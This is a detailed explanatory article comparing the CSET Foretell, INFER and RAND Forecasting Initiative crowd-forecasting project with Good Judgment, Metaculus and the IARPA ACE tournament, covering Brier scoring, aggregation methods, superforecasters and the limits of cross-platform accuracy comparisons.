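# CSET Foretell and INFER compared with Good Judgment, Metaculus and other forecasting efforts

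## Before 2020: the US intelligence tournament, Good Judgment and Metaculus

Crowd forecasting estimates how likely future events are by asking many people for probabilities and combining their answers into a single probability, called a crowd forecast. The questions are narrow enough for a judge to settle by a fixed date, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

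The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started CSET Foretell in 2020 to forecast questions about technology and security policy. The project moved to the University of Maryland in 2022 under the name INFER, became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024, and had closed by August 2026. Much of its method came from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells forecasts, also came out of that tournament. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, started independently of it in 2015.

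### The Brier score

To say that one crowd forecasts better than another, one needs a score. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N questions, with p the probability a forecaster gave and o the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not):

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Someone who gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not happen and 0.04 if it does. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Many papers on the tournament, including *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), use Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors on "yes" and on "no". That version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the score on a two-outcome question.

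Forecasters get the lowest expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The forecaster can't change the second term, which depends on the question. Even for someone who knows the true odds, it is 0.25 for a coin flip and under 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can therefore beat an excellent one with hard questions, so raw Brier scores from two platforms that ask different questions are poor evidence about which is better. Scores also depend on when forecasts are made, since most questions get easier as their closing date approaches.

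### The ACE tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In 2010 IARPA and its programme manager Jason Matheny asked academics for ways to improve forecasts by mathematically combining many independent judgments, according to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015). The programme that followed, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), held four tournaments, each a year long, between 2011 and 2015.

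Five research teams competed, and IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists their prime contractors as Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley contract paid for the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, some of the money passed through Berkeley because they were leaving for the University of Pennsylvania when the award came through.

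Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) describe in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* how each team built its own platform, recruited its own forecasters and ran a separate tournament on the same questions. The intelligence community chose the questions, and IARPA scored every team's daily probabilities by the same rule until each question closed. Because the questions and dates were the same for every team, the teams' scores could be compared directly, and no team could gain an advantage by picking easy questions.

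The tournament could not separate the effect of a team's methods from the skill of its forecasters, because a team that recruited better forecasters would beat another team using the same algorithm. IARPA addressed this in a 2017 follow-up, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, by randomly assigning forecasters to three research groups.

The Good Judgment Project clearly won ACE. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that over the first two years, the project's best algorithms had Brier scores 60% lower than the plain average of a control group, whose members worked alone and untrained, and 40% lower than those of the other teams (lower is better). The forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all forecast days.

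The researchers assigned volunteers to experimental conditions at random, so they could also estimate where the advantage came from. Tetlock and colleagues credited about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to a roughly 45-minute training module against cognitive biases, and to having people work in teams or prediction markets. Better statistical aggregation added another 35% over an unweighted average.

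The algorithm was fairly simple. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) explains that it converted probabilities to odds, p/(1 − p), and averaged their logarithms. It gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with a good record or evident effort. Two forecasters at 70% and 80% have odds of 2.33 and 4, and averaging the logarithms gives combined odds of 3.06, or about 75%. The team then raised the combined odds to a power estimated from data. With a power of 2, 3.06 becomes 9.33 and the crowd forecast becomes 90%. This step, called "extremizing", rests on the idea that each person holds only part of the available evidence, so a plain average is less extreme than the group's pooled knowledge warrants.

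The other, more famous innovation was superforecasters. At the end of the first year, the researchers took the 60 top performers, five from each of twelve experimental conditions, and put them in five teams of twelve. After that, they picked the top 2% every year. The table gives average second-year scores, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Group (from Mellers and colleagues, 2014) | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
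|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| In teams, with probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone started with Brier scores not far below 0.25, the score for always answering 50% (lower is better). Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as those people were in its last week.

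The scores of the 60 did not slide back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had put them at the top. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the evidence, put the share of superforecasters who kept their status from one year to the next at roughly 70%. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the forecasters themselves and how much to their treatment, because they also got a flattering label and able teammates. Tetlock and colleagues listed the effect of the label as an open question. The Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* notes that Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and objected that forecasters had chosen which questions to answer and when. The original analysis had standardised scores within each question, which handles the choice of questions better than the choice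 of timing.

### The classified market and the 30% claim

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts, who had access to secrets, by 30%. It comes from a November 2013 Washington Post column in which David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. People usually cite a later study for the figure, but that study made a different comparison.

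Analysts had the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened in 2010 on the intelligence agencies' classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd forecast. For example, a price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon implies a chance of about 60%. The analysts' market used points instead of money and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

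Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared the US intelligence community's prediction market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from the tournament's third year. Good Judgment's best method, "All Surveys Logit", was 34.7% more accurate. It combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and several dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The study did not test a pool of superforecasters alone.

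In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the consultancy Arb Research reviewed the studies it could find and concluded with 85% confidence that the popular reading was a misconception. Its main objection was that the comparison was between a sophisticated aggregation of polled probabilities and a thinly traded market. When Goldstein's team compared market with market, Good Judgment's traders and the analysts were about equally accurate. The plain average of Good Judgment's forecasters was notably less accurate than the analysts. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning algorithm after the fact from a long list, though several others came within 2% of it. Arb at first described the winner as "superforecasters", as members of the Good Judgment Project had in print, and corrected this after a reader pointed out who was in the pool.

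Other evidence fits the view that the format accounts for part of the gap. *Are markets more accurate than polls* (2019) reports an experiment in which traders had to state a probability before every trade. When suitably combined, their stated beliefs were at least as accurate as the market's prices. The same people produced both, so the difference lay in how the researchers combined their opinions. Tetlock also says, in an account that AI Impacts quotes, that Good Judgment's lead of 25 to 30% over the analysts' market was about the size of the superforecasters' lead over Good Judgment's own market.

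In Good Judgment's reply, two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, conceded most of this. They agreed that no data compare superforecasters with analysts on the same kind of platform, but they offered an indirect comparison. A superforecaster-only market in the fourth year did about as well as All Surveys Logit, which had beaten the analysts' market the year before. They also noted that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published, so he may have seen different data.

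The analysts' market may not even have measured expert opinion. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Arb's review, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been trading on the price of the rouble. The evidence still supports a useful claim, though a narrower one than the slogan, that the well-aggregated forecasts of a large crowd without clearances beat those of a classified market by about a third on the same questions. It is unknown how analysts would have done with the same aggregation.

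Researchers also dispute whether the classified market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that it was in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. Because reports seldom contain numbers, they had five outside analysts read them and translate the prose into probabilities. Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that the analysts whose personal forecasts were good also extracted good forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The worst analyst's average error was more than double the best analyst's. The study's results may therefore reflect the analysts' forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

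Hardly anyone used the market's forecasts. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues guessed that 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had ever cited them. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the agencies, at first agreed to bring the market into regular analysis, but then handed management of the market back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent system lay outside their research mandate, and funding ran out in 2020. Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals why this happened. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the answers, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the tools were in 48%. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or opaque methods. Most of the interviewees had some connection with forecasting, so these are the views of insiders and sympathisers.

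The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence* adds that IARPA had favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of policy relevance.

### SciCast, Good Judgment Inc. and Metaculus

IARPA also tried forecasting on subjects closer to Foretell's. George Mason University, one of the five ACE contractors, had run a prediction market on world events called DAGGRE. Its successor, SciCast, a public site for questions about science and technology, went online in December 2013. *This Is How America's Spies Could Find the Next National Security Threat* (Tucker, 2014) gives drone delivery and the price of Bitcoin as examples of its topics. The economist Robin Hanson had designed SciCast's combinatorial market, as he described in *Announcing: SciCast* on Overcoming Bias. In such a market, traders can bet on links between questions, so a change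 in one probability also changes related ones.

IARPA counted more than 10,000 participating scientists and engineers and over 700 questions, and reported accuracy up to 40% better than its benchmarks. The site still went on hiatus after losing its main funding. A firm called Inkling had built the site's interface. Inkling's co-founder, Adam Siegel, later led Cultivate Labs, which supplied the software for both Foretell and Good Judgment's public site.

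Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues turned the Good Judgment Project, which had won ACE, into a company, Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions and training to governments and businesses. In 2015 it opened Good Judgment Open, where anyone can forecast for free and where the company looks for new superforecasters. The site's crowd forecast is the median of the most recent 40% of forecasts, a simpler method than the algorithm that won ACE. Individual forecasters receive Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale. The lack of the ACE algorithm may matter little for the company's professionals, since Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that aggregation formulas generally do not improve superforecasters' accuracy by much.

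The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in 2015. Many of its questions stay open for years. Forecasters can give a probability distribution over a date or quantity as well as a single percentage. The main crowd forecast, called the community prediction, is a median of each person's latest forecast, with more weight on recent ones.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule instead of a squared one. Under the baseline score it adopted in late 2023, a forecast on a yes-or-no question earns 100 × (1 + log₂ p) points, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and a 50% forecast earns zero. An 80% forecast earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not. This rule penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier rule does. Raising a forecast from 80% to 99% for an event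 that does not happen increases the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.98, while the Metaculus loss grows from 132 points to 564. A second measure, the peer score, compares a forecaster with others on the same question, which removes much of the effect of question difficulty.

Matheny and Adam Russell connect IARPA with the later history of Foretell. Matheny managed SciCast's parent programme as well as ACE, and Intelligence Community News reported his appointment as IARPA's director on 3 August 2015. He left in 2018, founded CSET in 2019 and was in charge there when Foretell began. He went to the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND in July 2022, two years before the project moved there. Russell, an anthropologist, managed research programmes at IARPA before moving in 2015 to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He was chief scientist of ARLIS, the University of Maryland's intelligence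 and security laboratory, when INFER started there in January 2022.

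## 2020 to 2025: what Foretell and INFER were for, and who forecast on them

Few officials had ever used the intelligence agencies' prediction market, and CSET's researchers thought this was partly because of its questions. A forecast about whether China will fire on a ship before a given date can be checked, but policymakers want to know where US-China relations are heading. CSET started Foretell to connect specific, checkable questions to the broader ones policymakers care about.

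### Three hosts

CSET announced Foretell on 8 June 2020 as a pilot project to forecast what technology and security would look like in 2025. Readers of CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) could register to forecast, suggest questions or email whole scenarios to CSET. Cultivate Labs built and ran the website under all three of the project's hosts. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters by October 2020, most of them graduate students, and nearly 2,000 by the end of 2021.

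On 31 January 2022, Foretell moved to ARLIS and became INFER. Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, promised that US government policymakers would define the questions and that the answers would directly support their decisions on policy and resources. This was a more ambitious aim than CSET's, which had been to offer Foretell as a resource for anyone's policy analysis.

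Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, provided the money, recommending $7,993,780 over two years for ARLIS to develop two forecasting platforms. One was INFER's public site, and the other was apparently the site for government staff that INFER planned to open in 2023. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) later described INFER as a public site "with the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future", which suggests that the second platform had not opened by then.

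Nuño Sempere, one of Foretell's most successful forecasters, wondered in the *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022* where INFER's $8 million grant was going. He had seen Metaculus hire people and run more contests after getting a $5.5 million grant, but INFER looked much as he would have expected without one, and its rewards for forecasters stayed small. He suggested several innocent explanations, including university overheads, slow spending and the cost of the planned government site. Forecasters' pay can't account for much of the grant. Paying each of the 86 people on INFER's 2022 paid roster $300 a month would have cost about $310,000 a year, less than a tenth of the grant's annual average.

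RAND and Cultivate Labs partnered in February 2024, and RAND launched the project under its new name that September. RAND staff began forecasting alongside the public. The project was now a "methods center" in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, and RAND wanted it to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025).

### Turning a scenario into forecast questions

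Foretell's main idea was decomposition, which means breaking a broad policy question into narrow ones that can be settled by a set date. Philip Tetlock had proposed grouping short-term questions that would together bear on a large debate. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) set out a simplified version of his proposal with a worked example.

They began with scenarios, which are descriptions of the world three to seven years ahead. In one, "Domestic & Securitized", US-China tensions have risen, the economy has weakened and the AI industry depends more on defence money. Next they listed "predictors", or trends that would point towards each scenario. Rising US-China tensions are a predictor of Domestic & Securitized. Nobody can observe tensions directly, so they chose four metrics to stand in for them: trade between the two countries, a type of US visa issued to Chinese citizens,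 American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

Each metric then became a forecast question. Forecasters saw the past figures for US-China trade and predicted the future ones, and the crowd forecast for 2021 was $505 billion. To judge whether that was surprising, Page and colleagues extended the historical trend with a standard smoothing formula. The crowd forecast was $142 billion below the trend line. They divided this gap by the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which the formula expected the figure to fall, which was $156 billion:

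Trend departure = 142 / 156 ≈ 0.9

Dividing the gap by the interval puts metrics with different units on one scale and accounts for how erratic each one has been. Actual trade in 2019 was only $109 billion below its trend line, but the interval then was $71 billion, so the departure was 1.5, larger than the departure for the bigger gap.

The other three departures were 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for airspace incursions. The unweighted average of all four is about 0.6, so the crowd expected tensions to rise faster than history would suggest. With half the weight on trade and a tenth on airspace, the weighted average is 0.8.

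In the last step, Page and colleagues related the results for five predictors to three scenarios. In the second scenario, "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall while the AI industry booms and works remotely. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", both tensions and the industry grow.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
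| Rising US-China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| More Defense Department spending on AI research | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| More commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| More skilled migration | −0.3 | For | Against | Not a predictor |
| More remote technology work | 5.2 | Against | For | Not a predictor |

They concluded that the first and third scenarios were nearly tied and that the world was moving away from Virtually Integrated. They did not compute a score for each scenario because, with so few metrics, another round of averaging would magnify errors.

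They were right to stop there, because taking plain averages reverses the published conclusion. Counting each departure as positive when it favours a scenario and negative when it doesn't, the averages are 0.86 for Virtually Integrated, 0.33 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −0.86 for Domestic & Securitized. The reversal is caused by a single metric, remote software engineering jobs, in the first year of the pandemic. Even with the crowd's forecasts, analysts still had to decide which metrics mattered and how much.

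INFER kept decomposition but began it with government officials, who worked with its staff to break questions about the next ten years or more into events they could track sooner. According to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022), the first subjects were US competitiveness in AI, microelectronics, the global AI race and synthetic biology. In 2023 INFER added workshops with intelligence and defence experts on Iran's nuclear capabilities and on semiconductor supply chains. Under RAND, requests came from RAND's researchers and the policymakers they supported.

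### The crowd as referee between experts

In 2021 CSET used its crowd of forecasters to judge between experts who disagreed about how relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would change over five years. Google employees had protested in 2018 against their company's work for the department, and the experts differed on how deep the rift was and whether it was healing.

*Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes a study of 17 people with a professional interest in the subject. They included Jack Shanahan, formerly of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic. Interviews produced two measures of the relationship (contracts, and the department's access to technical talent) and six factors that might affect it, such as Chinese military aggression and employee protests. Page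 then chose 19 metrics to represent them.

The experts forecast the metrics once, in a survey where they also said how each factor would affect the relationship. Page could therefore separate disagreements about whether something would happen, such as China becoming more aggressive, from disagreements about its effect, such as whether it would push the Pentagon and technology companies together. Only the first kind is a question for forecasters. On Foretell, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts on the same metrics by 4 November 2021.

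Ten experts expected the relationship to improve, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. Page compared the ten optimists with the other seven and found statistically significant differences on three metrics, with the crowd closer to the seven on each. The optimists expected 28% of Americans to have low confidence in the military in 2024, while the other experts and the crowd expected 31%. The optimists forecast that five big technology companies would have combined annual revenue of $2.6 trillion in mid-2024, while the other experts and the crowd forecast $2.3 trillion. For those companies' annual defence contracts, the optimists forecast $1.9 billion, and the other experts and the crowd forecast $1.4 billion.

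These results are suggestive at best. With 19 metrics and the usual 5% threshold, about one difference should look significant by chance, and 17 people are a small sample. The revenue result doesn't settle much either, because a crowd's revenue forecast can't resolve the experts' disagreement about how revenue would affect the relationship. Nearly half of the hopeful group thought a stronger technology sector would improve it, and nobody in the other group did.

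The crowd did not always side with the less hopeful experts. The hopeful experts put the chance that employees at a big technology company would protest against defence work within a year at 38%, and the less hopeful experts put it at 56%. The crowd's forecast was 25%, more optimistic than either group's.

Foretell's users also had more time, since they could keep updating their forecasts after the experts had answered. They probably raised their forecasts on start-up funding because of a new quarter's figures, which the experts had not seen. Two of the participants, Catherine Aiken and Igor Mikolic-Torreira, worked at CSET, and Aiken had helped write the October 2020 brief.

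Page acknowledged that the method left out hard-to-measure factors that several experts considered critical, such as AI regulation and the Defense Department's culture. He suggested that experts with outlying forecasts should reconsider them, but none of the study's four steps involved checking whether any had. The study therefore found disagreements that a crowd might help to resolve, but didn't test whether the crowd resolved them. Page wanted to go on to conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if a government did or didn't adopt a policy.

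### Three kinds of reader

The project, Good Judgment and Metaculus all ask crowds for probabilities, but they have different people to satisfy.

| | The project | Good Judgment | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and money | CSET, then ARLIS, then RAND; an Open Philanthropy grant paid for INFER | A company that sells forecasts and training | A public-benefit corporation with grants and tournament sponsors |
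| Who chooses the questions | CSET and outside experts, then US officials, then RAND researchers and the officials they support | Clients; on Good Judgment Open, the company and partners such as The Economist | Metaculus, with partners and sponsors |
| Intended reader | US intelligence, defence and diplomatic officials | Clients; on Good Judgment Open, the public | The public, officials and researchers |
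| What forecasters get | Rankings and small rewards; a monthly stipend for Pros | On Good Judgment Open, scores and a chance to become a superforecaster | Scores and prizes; paid work for Pros |
| What it publishes | Crowd forecasts, forecasters' reasons, regular reports and alerts | Crowd forecasts and scores on Good Judgment Open | Crowd forecasts, reports and some research papers |

The project's advantage was that its readers were officials with decisions to make. INFER sent them quarterly reports, and alerts when a crowd forecast moved sharply, as one did on protests in Russia in May 2022. Officials told INFER's staff that the reasons behind a forecast were at least as valuable as the number. Serving them made the project dependent on a few institutions, and outsiders could seldom see whether a report had changed anything.

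Good Judgment has customers, so it doesn't need a government sponsor. TechRound's *Good Judgment Inc Launches FutureFirst Forecast Monitoring Tool* describes how Good Judgment's superforecasters work in teams on clients' questions. Outsiders can't score forecasts that only the client sees. Good Judgment Open, the public site, has run a broader mix of challenges, including ones on Formula 1, film and music awards, and armed conflict. The sports and awards challenges give people practice and probably keep them coming back, but they are of little use to a defence ministry.

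Metaculus concentrates on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk. Anyone can check its forecasting record. It can ask questions that no official has requested, so many of its forecasts are not made for a particular decision-maker. Partnerships connect some of them to decision-makers. Metaculus worked with the Virginia Department of Health on the Omicron wave of COVID-19, and its Pro forecasters wrote a report on the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine.

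### The size of the crowd

The final archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative contains 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 forecasters on 409 questions, along with 183,752 written rationales. This works out to about 490 forecasts per question and roughly nine rationales for every ten forecasts. Activity per question was similar on Good Judgment Open, which reports an average of 474 forecasts from 160 people on its older questions. The rationales are more unusual than the number of forecasts, since they record why thousands of people changed their minds as events unfolded.

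The totals seem to cover all three phases. The archive lists seven seasons, and a forecaster's profile page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site shows five of them between 24 February 2020 and the end of 2024, the earliest of which ran under Foretell. The number of questions is less certain. Pros forecast on 233 questions in 2022, INFER counted 115 in 2023, and RAND counted 124 in 2024. Those three years already add up to 472, though questions that stayed open into a new year were probably counted twice. If the archive instead leaves some questions out, the true average is below 490.

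In 2022, INFER had more than 2,500 users, about 900 of them active, but its 86 Pros made about 60% of the forecasts (nearly 20,000 of roughly 33,000). CSET had started the Pro group by April 2021, and it had 50 members that year, chosen for their accuracy. There were 85 Pros in 2023, from 26 countries, and 50 in 2024. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* reports that by 2025 Pros earned $200 a month for eight to ten hours' work. RAND preferred them to forecast every week, so a question with 490 forecasts had far fewer than 490 forecasters.

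RAND also hired six Pros in 2024 to coach its analysts in forecasting, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) explains.

### The same people on several platforms

Many of the best forecasters on Foretell and INFER also had forecasting records elsewhere. The clearest example is Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose team of Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland won Foretell's team competition in 2020 and 2021. The site ranked people by relative Brier score, which adds up the differences between a forecaster's scores and the crowd's on the same questions, so a negative total is better than the crowd's. In 2021 the team scored −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for Foretell's own Pros.

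All three also did well on Good Judgment Open. Their Brier scores there, where lower is better, were 0.185 for Yagudin (median 0.275), 0.206 for Sempere (median 0.29) and 0.23 for Lifland (median 0.301). Lifland also won one tournament on Metaculus and came second in another.

Samotsvety's website profiles 16 members. Eight were superforecasters, and three of those eight (Jonathan Mann, Tolga Bilge and a forecaster called belikewater) were also INFER Pros. Another superforecaster, Juan Cambeiro, worked as an analyst for Metaculus. The profiles show that the same people could be near the top on Good Judgment, INFER and Metaculus, but we can't tell from a successful group's list of its own achievements how much the wider crowds overlapped.

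The platforms recruited from each other too. RAND chose a few of its Pros for their records on similar sites. It also sponsored a student tournament on Metaculus in late 2025, with $10,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2025), and Metaculus advertised a year as a RAND Pro as one of the possible benefits.

Some forecasters moved into policy research. Lennart Heim joined Foretell as an "ambassador", meeting a group every two weeks to work on forecasts, and became a Pro. From January 2024 to December 2025 he worked at RAND on compute, the computing power needed to develop advanced AI. In RAND's interview series *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he said that through forecasting he had seen signs of compute's growing importance before they appeared in Nvidia's share price. Jordan Despanie, also interviewed for the series, went from trading on the prediction market PredictIt to forecasting as a Pro and then to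 a technology policy fellowship at RAND.

The project and Good Judgment Open also shared a software supplier, Cultivate Labs. The company supplied software for Cosmic Bazaar too, a forecasting tournament that the British government launched in April 2020, as The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported. Sharing a supplier matters less than sharing forecasters, because using the same software doesn't give two crowds the same opinions.

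Agreement between platforms is weaker evidence when they share forecasters. Suppose two crowds' errors have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so averaging halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated but reduces it by only a tenth if the correlation is 0.8. When Metaculus and INFER both give an event a 70% chance, some of the same people may have contributed to both forecasts using the same reasoning. Crowds with no members in common can also copy each other, since both sites publish their forecasts.

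Nobody seems to have measured the correlation, and outsiders would struggle to do so because most forecasters use pseudonyms. Agreement between INFER and Cosmic Bazaar would probably be better evidence than agreement between INFER and Metaculus, because Cosmic Bazaar's British forecasters were less likely to be on INFER already. According to The Economist, they were civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. INFER and Cosmic Bazaar asked their forecasters some of the same questions in 2023, on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) mentions "comparative insight" from the exercise but gives no figures.

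## 2021 to 2026: attempts to compare accuracy across platforms

IARPA could rank the teams in ACE because they all forecast the same questions over the same dates. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Foretell or INFER against either Good Judgment or Metaculus. Most existing comparisons are either between the project's forecasters and something other than a rival platform, or between platforms that used different questions.

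### The project's own evidence

In March 2021 CSET analysed the 16 resolved Foretell questions that had asked forecasters to predict the future value of a metric. It compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from past data. It divided each error by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, as it had done when measuring departures from trend.

For US-China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. As a fraction of the interval's width, the projection's error was 75/151, or 0.5, and the crowd's was 50/151, or 0.3. Over all 16 metrics, the crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was closer on nine metrics and the projection on two. CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

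The nine-to-two split is weaker evidence than it looks, because a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time if the crowd and the projection were equally good. But the difference in average error doesn't depend on one lucky forecast. The projection's largest error was 1.6, on remote software jobs in the pandemic, where the crowd's error was 0.1. Without that metric, the average errors are still about 0.47 for the projection and 0.29 for the crowd.

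The formula was easy to beat in 2020 because it used only past values of each metric, while forecasters could also read the news. Some questions also stayed open into the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen some of the data that would decide them. Where this risk seemed high, CSET recalculated the crowd forecast at an earlier date and found no material difference. Two of the crowd's misses were about facial recognition. Forecasters expected funding for facial recognition companies and negative press coverage to stay on trend, but both fell well below it.

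The other result came at the end of 2024, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative reported that its 50 Pros had beaten the wider crowd consistently all year. It published a chart of the Pros' cumulative relative Brier score, which fell as questions resolved (lower is better), but gave no figure for their lead. Their win was unsurprising because RAND had picked them for their past accuracy and paid them to keep forecasting.

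Neither result involves another platform. One compares Foretell's crowd with a trend line and the other compares RAND's Pros with RAND's crowd, so neither shows whether Metaculus would have been more accurate.

### Platform scores from AI research

Researchers who test AI systems on forecasting need thousands of questions with known answers, so they collect them from several platforms. The 2022 dataset Autocast combined questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and Foretell. The crowds' accuracy on it was 92.8%, but that figure covers all three sites together.

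Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published a score for each platform in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They also included two prediction markets, Polymarket, where people bet real money, and Manifold, where they bet play money. They kept 5,516 yes-or-no questions out of 48,754 and used the 914 that opened from June 2023 onwards as a test set. The table gives the crowds' Brier scores on that set (lower is better).

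| Platform (from Halawi and colleagues) | Test questions | Crowd's Brier score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | 0.104 | 0.005 |
| Polymarket | 300 | 0.127 | 0.006 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 0.157 | 0.013 |
| Manifold | 297 | 0.200 | 0.005 |
| INFER | 4 | 0.310 | 0.086 |

INFER ranks last, with a score worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But it had only four questions, so one miss could change its average substantially. If its crowd gave an event an 80% chance and the event didn't happen, the forecast would score 0.64, adding 0.16 to an average of four questions but only about 0.002 to an average of 275. If INFER's four questions included one such miss, the other three averaged 0.20, the same as Manifold's score.

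Even at face value, a standard error of 0.086 puts INFER's long-run average between about 0.14 and 0.48, and the true range is probably wider. INFER's crowd was on the right side of 50% in 53.3% of cases, or 8 out of 15, so Halawi and colleagues apparently calculated the standard error from about 15 forecasts made at different dates on the same four questions. They acknowledged that treating such forecasts as independent probably makes the standard errors too small.

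### Why the other scores don't rank the platforms either

Metaculus and Manifold had nearly 300 questions each, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between their scores of 0.104 and 0.200, but differences in their questions may. When Halawi and colleagues sorted the same test set by topic, the crowds' scores ranged from 0.063 on health and biology to 0.171 on sports. That spread is slightly larger than the gap between Metaculus and Manifold, so a site with many sports questions could score much worse than its forecasters' skill would suggest.

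Question format also affects scores. Halawi and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no ones. An election with ten candidates then becomes ten questions, nine of which resolve "no", and most of those are easy to forecast. But the crowds' forecasts between 30% and 70% scored 0.240, barely better than 0.25. A platform that serves officials should ask plenty of questions with this much uncertainty, because officials have little use for a forecast of something they already know.

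Timing is another problem. Halawi and colleagues sampled each crowd forecast at up to five dates, with growing gaps between them. For a question open for 70 days, the dates are roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69, and for one open for a year, they are days 3, 11, 34, 112 and 364. At the third date, the first question has 57 days left before its deadline and the second has 331. If the event happens early, the later dates, which usually have the easiest forecasts, drop out. The crowds' average score was 0.162 on the first three dates alone, compared with 0.149 over all dates.

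Platforms also differ in how they combine individual forecasts into a crowd forecast. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus published two crowd forecasts on whether it would invade that year. According to *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine*, the median was 79%, while the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records, was 65%. Their Brier scores were 0.04 and 0.12, so the choice of formula can nearly triple the score for the same people answering the same question.

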